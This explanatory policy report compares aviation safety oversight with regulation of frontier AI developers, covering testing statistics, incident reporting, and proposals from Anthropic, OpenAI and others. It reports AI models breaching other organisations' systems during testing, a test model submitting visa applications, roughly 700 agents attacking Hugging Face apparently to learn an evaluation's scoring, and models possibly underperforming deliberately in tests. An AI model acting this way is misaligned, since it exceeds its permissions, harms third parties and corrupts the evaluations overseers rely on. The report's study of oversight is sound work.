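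Reports are also protected less broadly than in aviation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code calls for internal reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who raise serious dangers, and it exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. Aviation rules go further by restricting the use of voluntary reports in disciplinary and legal proceedings, which encourages people to report their own mistakes as well as their employer's.

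### Rare disasters and short records

The main objection to a safety management system for AI is that it needs known hazards and frequent small failures. An airline knows what a runway excursion looks like, and its pilots report many poor landings for every serious accident. A developer worried that a model might help someone build a biological weapon has no comparable record. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation's incident reporting as a useful precedent, but adds that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree far more about what to measure than about an airworthiness standard.

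Testing cannot easily fill the gap. Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million trials without a failure, the upper bound is three in a million, so the system could still fail 3,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

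Aircraft makers cannot fly a new design for three billion hours either, so they estimate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI models have no components that engineers can evaluate separately like this.

The calculation also favors the developer by assuming that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million test prompts might consist of 1,000 basic requests, each reworded 1,000 times. If the model treats every version of a request alike, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound then rises to three failures in a thousand uses, or three million in a billion.

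Attackers make the problem worse because they learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing attacker who uses the lessons of 100 failed attempts to design the next one. Once someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, other people can use it against every copy of that model. Touzet and colleagues also warn that models may come to underperform deliberately in tests. If a model did this, a longer run of clean results would not be reassuring.

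### Deciding without precise probabilities

Defenders of risk management reply that a company can make a reasonable decision without knowing a probability precisely. Touzet and colleagues describe one method that uses broad bands of likelihood and breaks a scenario into steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

An invented example shows how the method works. A model certainly has a dangerous capability, and experts put the yearly chance of a serious attempt at misuse between 1% and 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds between 2% and 20%. The yearly risk of successful misuse is therefore between 0.02% and 2%. A company that tolerates a yearly risk of at most 1% cannot tell whether it is over the limit, so a cautious rule would make it act as though it were. If better safeguards cut the highest plausible success rate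 from 20% to 5%, the top of the range would fall to 0.5% and the company could proceed.

Experts can base their estimates on evidence of what a model can do. In a study by Malcolm Murray that Touzet and colleagues review, cybersecurity specialists looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Structured methods like this can reduce individual biases, but they help less if the whole group is wrong in the same direction. With so few real cases to check against, nobody may notice such an error for years.

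Some safety programmes avoid probabilities almost entirely. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which is meant to keep submarines watertight, certifies a boat only on verifiable evidence, such as tests and material records. It does not accept a calculation that flooding is unlikely. An AI developer could likewise refuse to proceed without positive evidence of safety. But Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method giving high assurance of safety for large language models with the most dangerous capabilities. The SUBSAFE rule, if applied strictly, would have stopped such models altogether.

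AI developers can make more immediate use of near misses. They have small failures to learn from, including successful attempts to get round safeguards and models that exceed their permissions during tests. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers near misses and voluntary reporting channels alongside mandatory reports.

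Aviation got its near-miss reports by making it safe to send them. In an opinion piece for CircleID, a pilot recalls reporting to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. The rules protected the pilot's identity and gave limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

The American government has been stricter with AI companies. It is building a system to receive early warnings from them, but the leaders of its AI task force said that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This threat may speed up reports of incidents that would become public anyway, but it gives companies little reason to volunteer minor ones.

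Even a generous reporting system would cover some dangers better than others. A developer can count attempts to misuse a model and learn which safeguards fail. It is much less clear what small, visible failure would precede a serious loss of control, and nobody would report behaviour that a model had successfully hidden. The objection is therefore strongest for the hazards that worry many AI researchers most. It is weakest for everyday misuse and security failures, where an SMS could start producing useful data at once.

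### One company in every role

In aviation, one company designs and builds an airliner, another flies it, and often a third maintains it. Each has its own safety management system, and an airline that finds a problem with an aircraft can complain to the manufacturer or buy from another one. A frontier AI developer typically designs, trains and tests a model, decides when to release it, and runs it for its customers. A manager under pressure to release the model may therefore face no check from an independent organisation.

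The arrangement has advantages too. A developer that runs its own model can watch how people use it, and can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once, whereas an aircraft maker has to work through its customers. (A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up much of this control.)

Companies can recreate some of the missing separation internally. SUBSAFE gives different parties responsibility for design, for materials, and for construction and testing, so that each can be checked independently. Campos and colleagues propose that internal auditors report to a board committee instead of to the managers they audit. The layers in the White House accord follow a similar logic.

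Internal separation still leaves everyone with the same employer. Boeing's written procedures matched the official frameworks, but some of its workers doubted that they could speak up safely. An outside auditor is a stronger check if it can see unreleased models, talk to staff freely and publish unwelcome findings. That check is much weaker if the company chooses the auditor, sets its questions and keeps its report private.

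### Danger before release

An airliner puts few people at risk until it flies, but an AI model can cause harm without being released to the public, while its developer is training or testing it or when employees use it for their own work. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune* that in August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that another Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

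Rules that apply at release come too late for such cases. Under the EU Code, companies should assess risks throughout development, but the full model report is due only before a model goes on the market, so a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own staff might never have to submit one. SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and must send summaries of their assessments to the state, normally every three months.

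An SMS suits this problem better than product certification does, because it covers what an organisation does day to day. A developer could apply aviation's rules on managing change when it first gives a new model access to the internet, company code or the tools for training its successor. Someone would have to assess the risks, and a named manager would have to accept them, before access began.

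Campos and colleagues recommend repeating tests at set intervals during training, measured in computing power and in time. They would complete most of the other work before the final training run, while there is still time to build strong security and before a release date influences decisions. Developers can use past trends to predict which thresholds a new model is likely to cross. If the model turns out more capable than predicted, the company has to halt the run until its safeguards are adequate, and it needs to have decided in advance who can give that order.

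## Could governments oversee AI developers as they oversee aviation?

Governments could copy much of a State Safety Programme (SSP), and the European Union already has the legal powers for several parts of one. But no published proposal appears to use the SSP as its template. Most proposals focus on what companies must do and when a government may block a model, with little about the government's own duty to look for hazards across the industry.

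### What an SSP for AI would contain

To meet the policy, objectives and resources component of a State Safety Programme, a government would need a law that lets inspectors examine models, records and staff, and an authority with the money and expertise to use it. The EU comes closest because the AI Act lets its AI Office demand information and access to models. In the United States, California and other states have passed laws, but Congress has not. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release through partnerships with developers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the UK's code of practice for frontier AI as still emerging and without statutory force.

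A government's risk management would include investigating serious accidents, identifying hazards at the national level and requiring developers to run a Safety Management System (SMS). EU and Californian law cover much of what developers would have to do. None of the three governments appears to have an independent accident investigator for AI.

A government with a State Safety Programme could begin its search for national hazards with the breaches during testing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have disclosed. Each company can repair its own test environment, but the government would treat the breaches as one hazard. It would ask whether the companies shared software, contractors or mistaken assumptions, and could then set a common requirement.

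For assurance, the authority would inspect developers regularly and track safety across the industry. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them. National indicators are harder to choose. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. A government could start with cruder measures, such as the number of containment failures in tests and how long companies take to fix them.

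Promotion means sharing what the authority learns, which requires a reliable supply of incident reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has warned that the UK government lacks a central overview of AI incidents, according to *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*.

### Anthropic's framework

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The main duties concern four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

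| Provision | What it requires | Closest aviation counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A public document naming the officer primarily accountable, with yearly certification of compliance | SMS |
| Risk report | A public assessment at least every six months, including riskier models used only inside the company | SMS |
| Incident report | Notice to the government within 15 days of discovering a critical incident | Mandatory reporting |
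| Internal reporting | An anonymous channel for staff and a ban on retaliation | SMS |
| System card | Test results for each new model that is markedly more capable or has weaker safeguards | Product certification |
| Independent evaluation | An outside review of the models, the safeguards and the company's risk report | Both |
| Power to block | Limits on releasing or using models | Product certification and enforcement |

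The outside evaluator would see unredacted reports and the company's most capable models, question the company, and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. An aviation authority does something similar when it assesses an airline's SMS, but a private organisation would assess the AI company, at least initially.

Anthropic lists options for blocking models instead of settling on one. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop further releases until the developer corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

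Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this kind of testing with the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The comparison with airplanes is only partly right. An airliner cannot carry passengers until an authority approves its design, whereas a developer could release a model unless the agency found a violation. But the agency could stop a developer's releases because its safety process was poor, without showing that a particular model was dangerous, which is closer to suspending an airline's operating certificate than to refusing to certify an aircraft.

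### OpenAI's blueprint and the critics

OpenAI had published its own blueprint eight days earlier. As Khan describes it, CAISI would have to evaluate a frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check their internal controls and whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The audit resembles an SMS assessment. The CAISI evaluation resembles a certification test, except that the developer could release the model whatever the result. Much of the pressure on developers would therefore have to come from liability for severe harm, which the blueprint mentions only as a principle.

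Khan objects that the plan depends on evaluation methods and qualified assessors that do not yet exist and could take years to develop. If Congress overrode state laws first, as the blueprint would allow, those laws would lapse before the federal rules worked. Anthropic's framework handles this better because it would leave state laws in place until Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no mature group of independent evaluators, and proposes public or pooled funding, published standards and possibly licences to create one.

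The missing measurements matter less for overseeing safety management than for certifying models. The experts who reviewed Boeing learned a great deal by reading documents and interviewing employees. An AI inspector could likewise check whether staff feel able to report problems, or whether a named manager accepted the risks before a model received internet access, even if no one has agreed on how to measure loss of control.

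Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator. Axios expected accusations that Anthropic's proposal would lock in the company's dominance. The size thresholds spare small companies, but Khan warns that the similar duties in OpenAI's plan would still be a "tollbooth" for a start-up reaching the frontier. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, and an agency that keeps revising its standards remains open to influence from whoever knows the technology best.

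Public consultation and published reasons for each change would help. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Khan raises the simpler possibility that the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers. This is closer to how aviation is overseen, although the FAA's record with Boeing shows that government inspectors can be ineffective too.

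### What Anthropic's draft bill changed

In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework, but the bill was weaker than the framework in several respects.

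The framework had suggested standards and possibly licences for evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks.

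The draft also narrowed the grounds for blocking a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would report such a risk within 72 hours, but Commerce would have to make its own case to a federal court. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model could cause.

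The June framework had included court approval as one option, with good reason, because an administration might otherwise use the power against a company it disliked. But the framework also mentioned emergency orders that would lapse if a court did not uphold them. These would protect companies without requiring the government to win a lawsuit before acting. The FAA grounded most Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after the door-plug accident, and a regulator facing an imminent AI catastrophe would need to move at least as quickly.

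The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, but thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and containment failures. Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

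The draft differs most from aviation oversight in barring Commerce from setting standards. An aviation authority can reject an airline's SMS because it has standards to judge the system against. Commerce would receive evaluators' warnings but could not tell a developer what counts as adequate safety management.

### Investigating incidents without assigning blame

In a 2026 article that Ansari summarises, Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should improve its AI incident rules by borrowing two principles from aviation: reporting should be separate from liability, and independent authorities should investigate incidents.

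One argument for separating safety investigations from legal inquiries is that a company that expects its report to become evidence in a lawsuit will ask its lawyers to make the report as short as possible, and its engineers may stop writing down their doubts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) therefore makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an aviation safety investigation, "without apportioning blame or liability". *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that the information investigators collect may not be used to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Police and courts can still conduct their own inquiries, so a negligent company does not escape responsibility by cooperating with safety investigators.

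Independent investigation matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident, as the FAA did in the door-plug case. The FAA would have found that harder to admit if it had investigated itself. Ansari adds that without institutional separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them.

AI has little of aviation's system for reporting and investigating incidents. Public AI incident databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that these databases lack investigators like aviation's. Providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act investigate their own incidents, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that reporting a serious incident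 with a powerful general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weaker than aviation's, because a claimant might still use the facts in the report.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach, and in August the evaluation organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. METR depended on cooperation for its investigation because it is a private organisation with no legal power to demand documents or testimony.

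California, which does have legal powers, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The lawsuit allows the state to obtain evidence, but its purpose is to establish liability. It gives other developers a reason to be careful about what they tell an outside investigator after a similar incident.

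An aviation-style investigator would have had a right to the evidence, and could have examined the government's oversight and made recommendations to every developer. But METR was much faster than aviation investigators usually are. The National Transportation Safety Board took 17 months to determine the cause of the door-plug accident. In that time, an AI developer might replace the model involved several times. A public investigator for AI would need to issue interim findings within weeks.

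Aviation-style oversight of AI developers would also need broader reporting rules. Under Anthropic's framework, a break-in that injured nobody and involved no model theft might count as a critical incident only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Aviation authorities also collect reports of much less serious events.

### Certifying states instead of companies

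*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the closest international counterpart to ICAO's audits. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies or individual models, by checking whether each government's oversight met agreed minimum standards. National regulators would continue to oversee companies.

ICAO leaves penalties to its members, but Trager and colleagues would make them more systematic. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Certification could itself depend on enforcing these bans, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own access to markets and chips.

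A simple calculation shows the intended effect. A state that thinks only about money will comply when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *L* is what it would lose if other states cut it off, *p* is the chance that they would do so, and *C* is the cost of compliance. Suppose a country would lose $2 billion a year and sees a 50% chance of enforcement. It should be willing to spend up to $1 billion a year on compliance. If compulsory enforcement raises the chance to 90%, that figure rises to $1.8 billion.

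In aviation, *L* is large and enforcement is easy for many countries. Their airlines need foreign airspace and airports, and a government can see an aircraft arrive and refuse it permission to land. AI can cross a border over the internet, and customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. The chip controls would be easier to enforce but would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips or already has enough.

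Smaller states might still find the bargain attractive. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is a precedent outside transport. Its mutual evaluations have spread to more than 200 jurisdictions over thirty years, according to Ansari. However, banks give governments a clearer point of control than AI supply chains do.

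The United States and China are much harder to influence. Each has a large domestic market and may regard the strategic loss from slowing its AI industry as worse than any trade penalty. The United States has already restricted exports of advanced chips to China for its own reasons, so China could easily see chip restrictions imposed for safety as more of the same policy. If either country stayed out, the organisation might certify a hundred governments that have no frontier developer to supervise and miss much of the danger. But the small number of leading states makes a first agreement easier to negotiate, and Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if necessary.

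They leave military AI out because they expect arms control to be slower and more difficult. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but military and civilian AI are harder to tell apart than a fighter and an airliner. Their definition of civilian AI excludes only systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, so a company's model would remain covered even if an army later bought it. A government could avoid the rules by moving a project under its own control. Ansari found no technical control on the use of AI models that was adequate against a highly capable state running the system itself.

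The arrangements governments have made for AI since 2023 are much looser. Ansari lists the G7's Hiroshima Process, summits on AI safety, an agreement between the American and British safety institutes, and a proposed international network of such institutes. None of them certifies governments or imposes trade penalties. Ansari argues that cooperating states could add a shared authority to verify cryptographically signed records, such as the results of a model's capability tests. This would improve the evidence available to international inspectors without giving a reluctant power a reason to admit them.

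### Can international rules keep up?

ICAO held its preliminary review of Amendment 2 to Annex 19 in February 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the amendment became applicable in November 2026. In the meantime, ICAO consulted governments, received replies from 83 of them and eight international organisations, and reviewed the text twice more. States have another two to five years to implement the provisions on analysing safety data. At that pace, a treaty that specified tests for particular AI models would be obsolete long before it took effect.

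Even a simple computing threshold can become outdated quickly. In Ansari's example, a capability that normally requires 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation each time someone uses it. A rule that applies above 10²⁵ training operations would cover the first model but not the second, although both could have the same capability.

ICAO partly avoids this problem by keeping technical detail out of its binding rules. The duty to assess risks is in Annex 19, while the sample risk matrix is in a manual that ICAO can revise without a vote by governments. An AI agreement could similarly require every developer to name an accountable executive, report serious incidents and assess risks before giving a model new powers. Those duties would make sense for almost any model, and national regulators could update the tests and thresholds every few months.

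Guidance can fall behind too. ICAO scheduled a manual on protecting safety information for the last quarter of 2026, when the amended rules were already taking effect. But faster revision leaves less time for public scrutiny, which makes regulatory capture easier. An AI regulator could publish urgent guidance immediately with an expiry date, then consult before making it permanent.
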